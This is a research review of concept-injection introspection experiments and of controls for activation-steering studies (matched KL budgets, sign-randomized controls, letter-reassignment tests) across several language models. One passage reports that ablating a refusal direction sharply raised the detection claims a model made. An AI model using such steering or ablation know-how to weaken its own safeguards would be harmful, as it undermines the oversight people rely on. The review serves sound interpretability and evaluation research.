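In concept injection, a researcher adds a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. The researcher knows what was injected, so they can check the answer. Several teams have run this experiment since 2025 and disagree about what it shows, partly because they used different readouts.

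Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the method on Anthropic's Claude models and scored their sampled text. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread." and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The vector was injected from just before this question to the end of the reply.

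Another Claude model graded the replies, counting a reply as a success only if it claimed a detection and then named the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the regular Claude models never claimed a detection.

A vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, so naming the concept is weak evidence that the model detected the injection. The 2026 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* therefore treats the model's "yes" as the result that most needs explaining. To check that the vectors don't simply push the model towards "yes", Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". The share of "yes" answers did not rise. Random vectors had to be larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then only 9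 of 100 trials succeeded.

### Removing the vector before the question

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues changed both the intervention and the readout. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers. As a model reads, it stores vectors for every position so that attention at later positions can look them up. This store is the KV cache (short for "keys and values"), and the experiment uses it in four steps:

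1. The model processes a first message, which describes the experiment, and a short fixed reply, while a steering vector acts on layers 21 to 42.
2. The researchers switch off the vector but keep the KV cache.
3. They add a second message asking whether the model detects an injected thought, and begin the reply with "The answer is".
4. They read the probability of "yes" as the next token.

The text is the same with and without the injection, and the vector is off while the model processes the question. Any difference in the probability must therefore come from the stored activations.

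The injection alone raised the probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%, averaged over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added to the first message a document that explained how a model could access its earlier activations and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

Only the first of these effects requires a finer measure than sampled replies. Detecting it by sampling would take about 39,000 replies per condition, compared with about 13 for the second. A researcher who sampled replies could therefore have easily found the second effect, but only with the right prompt.

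The prompt affects the results in ways that are hard to explain. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of document, including none. They scored each combination by averaging the probability of "yes" with an injection and of "no" without one, so chance is 50%. The accurate description scored 50% with no document and 70% with the explanatory one. Falsely telling the model that the researchers had retrained its weights scored 84% with the same document, so a correct "yes" doesn't show that the model can tell what kind of intervention took place. A vague question about whether any concept seemed salient also scored 84% when the document was meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered the score from 75% to 38%, because "yes" became almost certain even without an injection.

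The controls were mostly reassuring. Under the accurate description, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points for questions with a clear answer, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" It changed by up to 25.8 points for four questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. That is less than the 39.1-point change for the injection question with the explanatory document, but the changes for the misconception questions were larger with some other documents. Across 16 prompts, concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 points on average, compared with 0.24 points for random vectors of the same length.

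The clear questions are a weaker control than they seem, because the log-odds of "yes" can rise a lot while its probability stays near zero. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is an increase of 4.4 nats in log-odds. The same increase on a question where "yes" starts at 0.001% would raise it only to 0.08%, which is within the reported limit.

### Which concept was it?

The probability of "yes" can't show whether the stored activations carry information about the concept itself. To test this, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts and gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of all nine plus "no injection". They scored the numbers as candidate answers, dropped "no injection" and rescaled the rest to sum to one. They then computed the mutual information between the injected concept and the answer:

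$$I = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{injected concept}), \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information is how much knowing the injected concept reduces the uncertainty about the answer. With two equally common concepts, the mutual information is 1 bit if the answer is always right, 0.53 bits if the answer is right 90% of the time, and zero if the answer is right half the time.

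With nine concepts, the maximum is $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. An answer that reliably identified which half of a list the concept was in would carry 1 bit. Under the accurate description, the result was 0.61 bits with no document and 1.05 bits with the explanatory one. The best of the 24 combinations gave 1.66 bits.

This information was spread very unevenly over the concepts. These are some of the results behind the figure of 1.05 bits:

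| Concept | Probability of this answer when injected | Average probability of this answer |
|---|---|---|
| programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

"Programming" was almost always the answer when it was the injected concept, but it was also a common answer when other concepts were injected. The answer "death" was less likely after an injection of "death" than on average.

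Mutual information measures how much the answer depends on the injected concept, whether or not the answer is correct. A model that always answered "truth" when "death" was injected and "death" when "truth" was injected would score as high as one that got both right. The calculation also leaves out the "no injection" option, so it can't show how often the model would have preferred it. Still, the answer is a number from a shuffled list, so neither a general push towards "yes" nor a tendency to write the concept's name could produce these results.

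### Reading the layers before the output

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues took these figures from layer 62, two layers before the end, using the logit lens. This method treats the residual stream after an intermediate layer as if it were the final one:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, norm is the model's final normalization, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is the next-token distribution the model would compute if it skipped its remaining layers.

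The injection's effect on the probability of "yes" appeared only around layer 48, although the vector acted on layers 21 to 42. With an injection, this probability approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The mutual information also peaked at layers 61 and 62 and then dropped.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar drop in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They selected trials in which the sampled reply denied an injection, which would all count as failures if judged by the reply alone. They then used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at each layer. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, and an appendix gives increases of a million times or more. The ratio then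 fell in the late layers.

The lens's results need careful interpretation because the model doesn't apply its output matrix at layer 60. The late drop could mean that the last layers suppress a signal, or that they correct an intermediate value that would not have become the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training after the initial text-prediction stage may teach models to deny unusual abilities, that claims to have such abilities are rare in ordinary text, or that the model defaults to "no" when a question is unfamiliar, but they did not test these explanations.

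In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) give some support to the first. In Gemma3-27B, a Google model, they found features (recurring patterns of activity) that promote "no" by default, and features earlier in the model that respond to injected vectors and suppress this default. When they removed a direction associated with refusal from the model's activations, claims of detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% of trials with an injection, and false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%.

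The removal may have raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% by making the model readier to answer "yes", without making its answers depend more on the injection. In log-odds, the rise is 2.7 nats. If the removal also added 2.7 nats in trials without an injection, the 7.3% rate of false claims would have started at about 0.5%. At that rate, 100 trials would more often than not contain no false claims.

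### A shift on unrelated questions

The blog post *Introspection or entropy?* argues that controls based on counting answers miss a general shift towards "yes". It tests 14 open models from five families with 50 concepts and measures the logit difference between "YES" and "NO" at the first token of the reply. The models are asked either whether they detected an injected thought or a factual question such as "Is the Earth flat?".

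The post subtracts the shift on the factual question from the shift on the detection question. If injection affected only the detection question, the difference would be clearly positive. The average difference was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16. But individual models ranged from 4.14 for a small Qwen model to −2.83 for Qwen-32B, so the two shifts differed substantially in some models even though the average difference was near zero.

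The post's explanation is that injection makes models less certain, pulling the gap between "YES" and "NO" towards zero. Questions with a large gap move furthest. Suppose, for example, that an injection shrinks every gap by 40%, and that "YES" and "NO" are the only possible answers:

| Question | Logit difference before | After | Probability of "YES" before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 | −6 | 0.005% | 0.25% |
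| Did you detect an injected thought? | −3 | −1.8 | 4.7% | 14% |

Counting answers makes the injection's effect look specific to the detection question, although both gaps shrank by the same proportion. Subtracting the logit shifts is also misleading. The result, 1.2 − 4 = −2.8, looks like strong evidence against detection but comes entirely from the different starting gaps. A fairer comparison would use factual questions that had the same gap as the detection question before the injection.

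To separate compression from a push towards "yes", the post reverses the test, using questions whose correct answer is normally "YES", such as "Is the Earth round?" and "Was this a control trial?". A push towards "yes" would make that answer more likely, while compression would make it less likely. Results for individual models were mixed, and in Gemma-1B both kinds of question moved towards "YES". Across all questions, though, large gaps between "yes" and "no" tended to shrink, whichever answer was favoured.

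Uniform compression of the log-odds toward zero does not fit Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' main result. With the explanatory document, the log-odds of "yes" rose from −4.8 to −0.4, so compression would have had to remove more than 90% of the distance to zero. A factual question that started at −10 would have ended near −0.85, with "yes" at about 30%, but the probability of "yes" on the clear questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. An equal shift of 4.4 nats in the log-odds on every question could have gone unnoticed.

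In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected a vector while Llama 3.1 8B processed one sentence, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought in that sentence. The strongest injection at the earliest layer moved the logit difference towards "YES" by nearly the same amount on this question (3.19) as on factual questions whose answer is "no" (3.22). Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

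The model appeared to detect the injected concept with 97% accuracy because Hahami and colleagues first counted any logit difference above the no-injection baseline as a "yes". That baseline was −3.96, so the model still favoured "NO" on average after the injection raised the difference by 3.19. Correcting for the baseline made the effect visible, but the injection also shifted the logits on factual questions, so the effect was not specific to detection.

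In Lederman and Mahowald's larger models, by contrast, the logit lens showed that steering mostly favoured "no" in the intermediate layers on unrelated questions whose answer is "no". This is evidence against a general push towards "yes" in those models.

Control prompts worded more like the detection prompt gave less favourable evidence that models can detect injections. At one layer and strength, steering led Qwen3-235B to claim in 29% of coherent replies that it had hands it could feel, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At that layer, the model claimed to have an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims. But at many other layers, it was as likely to claim an injection into another model, about which it had no evidence, as into itself.

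Lederman and Mahowald scored sampled replies from control runs without an injection. They found no false claims of an injection in 30 runs of Qwen3-235B, but they sampled with top-p at 0.8. That setting can exclude "yes" entirely, so the absence of false claims doesn't show that "yes" was improbable.

### Was the vector still active?

In a comment on *Introspection or entropy?*, one of the *Latent Introspection* researchers objected that the post had tested a different intervention. The post's code kept the vector active at every position after the injection point, including while the model processed the question and wrote the reply. According to the comment, this adds noise to the logits and directly makes the concept's name more likely.

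Lederman and Mahowald compared steering throughout the reply with steering that stopped at the end of the user's question. When steering stopped early, claims of detection were about as common, but the replies mentioned the injected concept much less often, especially when the injection was in the later layers. A correct name in a steered reply is therefore poor evidence that the model recognized the concept. This objection does not apply to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' numbered-list test, because the vector was already off.

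It is less clear that noise from active steering explains the shifts on factual questions. Hahami and colleagues steered only one sentence and still found almost identical shifts on both kinds of question. Their result may not generalize, because their model was much smaller than Qwen-32B and the large shifts came from injections in its earliest layers. A direct test would run both protocols on the same model with the same questions and report logit differences.

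### Detecting something without knowing what

*Introspection or entropy?* also tests whether a model's "yes" depends on which concept is injected. The researchers ask "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" while injecting the vector for either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades". If the concept mattered, the matching vector should shift the model further towards "YES". None of the 14 models showed a significant difference between matching and unrelated vectors.

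Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts. When Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. Correct names also tended to appear later in the reply than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is.

The activations can carry information about the concept even if the yes-or-no answer doesn't reflect it, so this does not contradict the mutual information in Qwen-32B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found the most information with a prompt under which the yes-or-no score was at chance. Across their 24 prompts, a larger effect on "yes" tended to go with more information (a correlation of 0.68), but the correlations in two larger models were weak and not significant.

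Hahami and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B could locate an injection, although its yes-or-no answers showed no specific effect. They injected a vector into one of ten sentences and compared the logits of the sentence numbers. The correct number had the highest logit in up to 88% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. When two sentences received injections of different strengths, the model picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time. A general shift towards answering "yes" can't explain either result. Accuracy on both tasks fell to chance when the vectors were injected in later layers instead of early ones.

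### Does the model recognize its own state?

The readouts show that an injection can still affect the model after the vector is removed, and that this effect can carry information about the concept. Lederman and Mahowald object that an effect can persist without the model recognizing it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They claim that the model can report an intervention and the injected concept, but leave open whether it monitors its own states.

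*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states that the input alone doesn't reveal, and the model must represent something about those states, such as that they are abnormal. Concept injection meets the first condition by design. But a simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever a vector is unusually long could give accurate reports without meeting the second.

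A weaker requirement is that models can tell an injection from a strange prompt. In one condition testing this, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unchanged. When the only options were "injected" and "not injected", Gemma-3-27B chose "injected" for 11% of the real injections and 49% of the obsession prompts.

Llama-3.1-70B also did poorly when "prompt manipulation" was added as a third answer. In one version of the test, it labelled 40% of the injections as injections and 38% as prompt manipulation. For the obsessive prompts, the figures were 17% and 28%, and most of the other answers were "nothing happened". The log-odds of "injection" against "prompt manipulation" were therefore about 0.5 nats higher after a real injection than after an obsessive prompt, so the answers may have carried some information about the type of intervention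 even though the labels were unreliable. This difference is only suggestive, because the results varied widely between concepts.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a strange prompt also changes the model's activations, so a model could have access to its state and still misidentify the cause. They have not run the three-way test with their own readout.

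Studies of the mechanism can rule out some simple explanations. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma3-27B usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors in each direction. If detection depended on a single direction that promotes "yes", at most one of the two opposite vectors could trigger it, but both did in 23% of the pairs. Compression would still fit this result, since it can work in either direction. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) traces the behaviour to a small circuit of attention heads that recurs in three model families.

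Singh and colleagues suggest testing directly what such a circuit responds to. To check whether it just detects long vectors, researchers should compare long vectors that occur without an intervention with interventions that leave the length unchanged. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment with random vectors is a partial version of this test. The random vectors were as long as the concept vectors but hardly changed the probability of "yes", which is evidence against a simple length detector in Qwen-32B. The model could still be responding to a meaningful concept that doesn't fit the text, without representing that concept as part of its own state.

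## How can an intended effect be told from a general disturbance?

Almost any change to a model's activations slightly changes its next-token distribution, so a KL divergence above zero shows only that the change reached the output. A shift in the margin between two answers is also weak evidence of the intended effect, because a push in an arbitrary direction can favor one answer too. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built a steering vector against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. In Qwen3-14B, the vector raised the margin of the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23. Random directions that disturbed the output on neutral text by the same amount raised it by 1.12 on average, so about a quarter of the vector's effect could be produced without any information about sycophancy.

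A matched control measures how much of an effect comes from general disturbance. The researcher runs a second intervention that is equally strong but lacks the content being tested, and attributes only the difference between the two effects to that content. "Equally strong" can mean that the two vectors have the same length or that they change the output by the same amount, and the result can depend on which definition the researcher uses.

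### Equal length or equal disturbance

Most studies use a random vector of equal norm as a control, which is usually too weak. Shafran and Geva found that the output is sensitive to only about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream, so nearly all of a random vector's norm lies along directions that hardly affect the output. A vector computed from real activations tends to lie more along the sensitive directions. At equal norm it therefore disturbs the output more, and this alone can make it look special.

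Luo and colleagues derive what matching the divergence does instead. For a direction $v$ added at a small strength $c$, the KL divergence is $\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\,v^\top G v$, where $G$ stands for the matrix $J^\top F J$ in Shafran and Geva's approximation. If $s$ is a behaviour score, such as a margin, the addition changes it by about $c\,v^\top\nabla s$. Solving the first expression for $c$ and substituting gives

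$$\Delta s \approx \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{v^\top \nabla s}{\sqrt{v^\top G v}}.$$

With $\kappa$ fixed, only the fraction depends on the direction, and it measures how far the score moves per unit of disturbance. A steering vector and a random vector of the same length can have different values of $v^\top G v$. If the value is four times as large for the steering vector, the random vector causes only a quarter as much KL divergence, and the researcher has to double the random vector's length for a fair comparison.

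*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) makes the same argument and tries to put it into practice. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models and asked them whether their computation had changed. Ferrara used sham runs, in which nothing was altered, to measure how often a model claimed a change anyway. For two models, Ferrara also searched for the strength at which a random direction moved the next-token distribution as far as the real intervention did, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence. The match was close in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (0.231 for the random direction against 0.234 for the intervention), but in Mistral-7B the random direction's effect was about 40% too large (0.080 against 0.057). The other six models had only a control of equal norm.

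These gaps did not affect Ferrara's main conclusion, because no model's answers distinguished the altered runs even from the sham runs. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the altered run received the higher detection score 50.07% of the time (counting ties as half), where guessing gives 50%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer every time, but it stated lower confidence after an intervention, and this separated altered from sham runs 64.7% of the time. A comparison with sham runs can't show whether the confidence fell because of this particular intervention or would have fallen after any disturbance.

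### A control that contains the content

Luo and colleagues tested their vector against 960 control directions in three families. Without looking at the behaviour scores, they scaled every direction until its average KL divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11 nats. The vector's effect was 4.23.

| Control family | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Controls that beat the vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the vector |
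|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation in the activations | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

(The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

The sign-randomized family looks like the strictest control. Luo and colleagues took the same differences between paired activations that they had averaged to make the steering vector, but flipped the sign of each difference at random before averaging. This was meant to remove the consistent direction and keep everything else about the data. The steering vector did not outperform this family at the significance level they had set in advance.

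But many of these controls still pointed largely along the vector. The four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Random signs make most of the average cancel, which leaves a short vector, but scaling it up to the KL budget makes it long again. Its direction then depends on how much of each single difference lies along the overall average. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the steering vector scaled to length one, the spread of the cosines is about

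$$A = \frac{\text{rms}(d_i^\top u)}{\text{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)},$$

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. Here $A$ was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58. The number of pairs does not appear in the formula, so collecting more data does not automatically fix the problem. Researchers can compute $A$ from the stored activations before running any steering.

Controls with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the vector had on average 73% of its effect, and those near 0.5 had 85%. Having a larger effect than random directions is therefore weak evidence that a vector is the one direction that matters. These figures come from one behaviour and one layer of one model, and the control families differ in more than their alignment with the vector.

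### A common budget for comparing directions

Researchers can also set a limit on divergence on neutral text and compare how much of the intended effect each direction achieves within it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* does this for a range of directions, from the one that best detects a concept in a model's activations to the mean difference, the usual steering vector. The limit applied to the average KL divergence at the next token of 200 neutral sentences, and was between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats depending on the model and concept.

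For truthfulness, the best detector moved the margin of the true answer only 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference did within the same budget. Directions near the detecting end had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. The budget allowed them 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength of the mean difference, which was too little to make up for the low cosine. Without a budget, a researcher could have matched the mean difference by using more strength. The best steering direction also stayed well towards the mean difference when the budget was a quarter or four times as large.

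The same study steered three models towards "unknown" on trivia questions and ran a random direction at the same budget. When the models' wrong answers were uncertain (seldom repeated in five samples), steering raised the share of "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for the random direction. Where at least one sample had been right, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the wrong answers, and the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. The corrections are therefore little evidence that the vector helps a model recall facts. The groups were small (33 to 71 questions), and the study's interpretation is that small pushes changed answers that were nearly tied.

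Two interventions can produce equal divergence on neutral sentences but disturb the task by different amounts. For example, a direction might have no effect on encyclopedia text but still disrupt answers to trivia questions. The alternative is to match the interventions' strength on the task prompts, but this also has difficulties.

### What to hold equal

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of matching the strength of interventions on the task. They wanted to know whether interventions built from different coefficients for the same activation have the same effect. The coefficients belong to a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set. Each direction, called a feature, is multiplied by a coefficient, and different methods can find different coefficients for the same activation.

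They took pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. The intervention computed the difference in a small group of features between the two sentences and added it to the activations of one of them, which should move the margin from "is" towards "are" or the reverse. The reference intervention used the autoencoder's own coefficients, and the alternative refitted them by least squares. Before comparing the effects, Zhang and colleagues rescaled the alternative to match the reference in one of several quantities. These are the results for 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B:

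| Quantity held equal | Average gap between the two effects, in nats | Lost answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total norm | 0.181 | 11 |
| KL divergence, full vocabulary | 0.021 | 0 |
| KL divergence, without the two answer tokens | 0.029 | 2 |

On 175 inputs, the reference made the other sentence's answer the more probable one, and the last column counts how many of these inputs the alternative failed to do this on. The two sets of coefficients seem to give different results for some sentences when compared at equal norms, but they give the same result for every sentence when compared at equal KL divergence over the full vocabulary.

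Some of that agreement may come from the matching itself, because the full divergence includes the changes in "is" and "are", the same tokens that define the margin. Zhang and colleagues therefore also matched the divergence over the remaining vocabulary alone. In the table above, most of the improvement remained. But on 40 inputs where the model chooses between "himself" and "herself", this matching succeeded every time, yet the average gap was larger than without rescaling. Their split of the KL divergence, described earlier, showed that this mismatch was in the choice between the two answers.

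On 24 of these gender inputs, matching the norm separately at each position left the smallest gap, 0.012, compared with 0.047 for matching the full divergence and 0.085 for matching the total norm. The two interventions had nearly the same direction on these inputs but distributed their norm differently across positions in the sentence. The sample is too small for a confidence interval, but it shows that matching the full divergence isn't always the better control.

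Matching each input separately also requires running the model repeatedly on the input being evaluated. Zhang and colleagues tried a version that needs less computation, on coefficients they had deliberately made different from the autoencoder's. They chose one scaling factor for all inputs, based on the average divergence on other sentences. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average gap only from 0.88 to 0.70, and the gap grew on 216 of 346 inputs. In the main test on that model, matching each input separately lowered the gap from 0.75 to 0.03. A budget set on neutral text is also an average, so it may leave similar mismatches on individual prompts.

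The 0.03 figure covers only the 478 of 504 inputs for which the search found a match. In a similar test with the gender sentences, 16 of 40 inputs matched. When Zhang and colleagues widened the search, the newly matched inputs generally had larger gaps than those already matched, so an average over matched inputs can leave out the hardest cases.

### Meaning or letter?

A steering vector can outperform every random control and still change something other than what the researcher intended. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tests for this in vectors built from multiple-choice questions. If C always stands for the intended answer while the researcher builds the vector, the vector may push the model towards the intended meaning or only towards the letter C, and the margin rises in both cases.

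The main test uses NormBank, a collection of behaviours labelled taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. Cooking food on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. The researchers built vectors for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using A as the answer for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. Then they kept the vector and its layer, position and strength fixed, and changed which letter stood for which label in the test questions.

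In a given answer format, let $a^+$ be the answer that expresses the label the vector should favour (the target) and $a^-$ the answer for the label it should move away from (the source). If these answers have $T^+$ and $T^-$ tokens, and $S$ is the summed log-probability from candidate scoring, the margin is

$$M = \frac{S(a^+)}{T^+} - \frac{S(a^-)}{T^-}.$$

The change in this margin under steering is the effect on the meaning. The effect on the old letters uses the same runs but subtracts the score changes of the letters that the two labels had when the vector was built:

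$$\Delta M_{\text{letter}} = \Delta S(\text{old target letter}) - \Delta S(\text{old source letter}).$$

Take a vector from taboo to expected, and let A now stand for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. If the vector carries the meaning, A should gain on B. If it carries the letter, C should gain on A, although C now means "normal". The table gives averages over the four models and the three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal norm:

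| Meaning of A / B / C | Effect on the old letters | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under the original assignment, the effect on the letters and the effect on the meaning are the same by definition, so a researcher who tested only that format would have reported a strong effect of 4.63 on social judgment. In every other format, the vector moved the old letters further than the meaning. Equal norm is a weak control, but that matters less here because both columns come from the same steered runs.

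The vector probably conveyed some of the intended content, though much less than 4.63 suggests. If it had acted on the letters alone, with the third letter staying midway between the other two, the meaning effect in the second row would have been about −1.5 (half the letter effect, with the opposite sign) instead of −0.33.

The letters also kept their lead on the 309 pairs of situations that a model judged correctly under all six assignments, so the models' poor accuracy on the task does not seem to explain that lead. Without steering, they chose the right label only 47% to 51% of the time on average, where guessing gives 33%.

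The letter C also always stood in the third row of the list. To separate the two, the researchers changed the order of the rows and replaced the letters with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3, which made 108 formats in all. They then compared the meaning, the place in the sequence (C, Z or 3) and the row:

| Model | Meaning | Place in the sequence | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
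| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

Qwen is the exception because its vector moved the meaning most. In all four models, the effect on the place in the sequence was largest with the original letters. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers.

### The part of the vector that did the work

The letter effect came from a small part of the steering vector. For a set of training prompts, the researchers computed the direction in which a small change to the activation most raises the logit of one letter over another. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, captured over 90% of this sensitivity. The part of the steering vector along these directions had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on the old letters, while the remaining 84.6% kept 1.0%.

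This experiment also shows how little a divergence says about the intended effect. The researchers drew random vectors from the same few directions, with the same length as the effective part. They measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence over the three answers, and the letter effect as a difference in probability:

| Added vector | Divergence over the answers | Effect on the old letters |
|---|---|---|
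| Effective part of the steering vector | 0.103 | 0.207 |
| Random vectors from the same directions | 0.091 | 0.009 |
| Remaining part of the steering vector | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The random vectors disturbed the answers almost as much but did not favour the old target letter. (The values are averages over ten draws, so pushes towards different letters can cancel in the last column, while divergences can't.)

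When the researchers recorded the activations earlier, at the end of the scenario and before the question and the lettered options, the vector's effect on the old letters fell by 98%. Its effect on the meaning, already small, also fell, so recording earlier did not produce a better vector.

Averaging vectors built under all six letter assignments helped more. It lowered the effect under the original letters from 4.62 to 1.26, but raised the effect when the model answered with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" from 2.85 to 3.91. The averaged vectors moved the meaning more than the identifiers in every model except Mistral, where the identifiers still moved slightly more.

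### Other tasks and free text

Inference-time intervention, which shifts selected attention heads, gave the same pattern on NormBank in the three models where it worked. Its effect on the old letters was 6.3 to 7.3 under every reassignment, while its effect on the meaning ranged from −3.1 to 1.7. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the effect on the letters was larger on average under all five reassignments, but in Qwen the effect on the meaning was larger every time. On Social Chemistry 101, where models rate actions as bad, ok or good, the effect on the meaning was larger on average under all five. That experiment used different layers, strengths and prompts, so the difference may not come from the task. Researchers therefore can't assume either outcome for a new vector and have to run the reassignment test.

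The same study also used published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to compare multiple-choice scores with free replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat. Three language models rated how strongly each of 918 replies showed the behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 10. For 180 of the replies, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with human ratings.

| Vector | Change in multiple-choice margin, 7B / 13B | Change in rating of free replies, 7B / 13B |
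|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 2.82 / 3.81 | 0.29 / 2.72 |
| Refusal | 2.80 / 3.76 | −0.36 / 0.10 |
| Sycophancy | −0.29 / −0.66 | 1.74 / 0.49 |

The refusal vector strongly raised the multiple-choice margin but did not make either model refuse more in free replies. A preference for one answer letter does not explain this, because swapping A and B left the effects of the refusal and hallucination vectors almost unchanged (0.94 to 1.10 times the original). The sycophancy vector raised the ratings of free replies on average but slightly lowered the multiple-choice margin. The free replies used twice the steering strength, so the effect sizes are not comparable between the two tests, but the stronger steering makes the lack of effect on refusal more surprising.

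### Checks for each readout

A divergence needs to be paired with a signed measure, because it doesn't capture the direction of a change. Luo and colleagues scaled their vector and its exact reverse to the same KL budget, so the divergence alone could not distinguish them, but the vector moved the margin by 4.23 and its reverse moved it by −3.90.

Candidate scores need to be checked with answers in more than one format, control questions that start from a similar margin (as in the concept-injection studies), and prompts that reverse the situation. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with the user wrong and one with the user right, and tested two models with two scoring methods. The vector against sycophancy improved scores on the prompts with a wrong user in all four combinations of model and method, but worsened scores on the prompts with a correct user in three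 of them. In those three, the vector may have made the model oppose the user in general, which a random control at equal divergence would not have revealed.

Tests on generated text need a control that uses a random direction at the same budget. One such direction corrected as many trivia answers as the steering vector did. An automatic judge also needs to be checked against human ratings. Luo and colleagues did this for free replies and found that their judge agreed with people too poorly to use for their main tests, scoring 0.56 when they had required 0.80.

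A finding of "no effect" needs a check that the same test can detect the effect where it is known to exist. Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to report interventions, and the trained copy correctly classified all 100 altered and 100 sham runs, so the test could have detected the ability in the untrained models. Luo and colleagues steered two models from English into French, and the steering vector outperformed all three kinds of control in both models.

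## Does a shift in probabilities predict what the model will write or do?

The refusal vector in the previous section raised the multiple-choice margin without making the models refuse more in free replies. This can happen because a probability readout measures the model at a position the researcher chose, after text the researcher chose. The model might not give its answer at that position, and it might never write that text. Even if the position and text are realistic, later computation can undo or amplify the shift.

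### Where the answer starts

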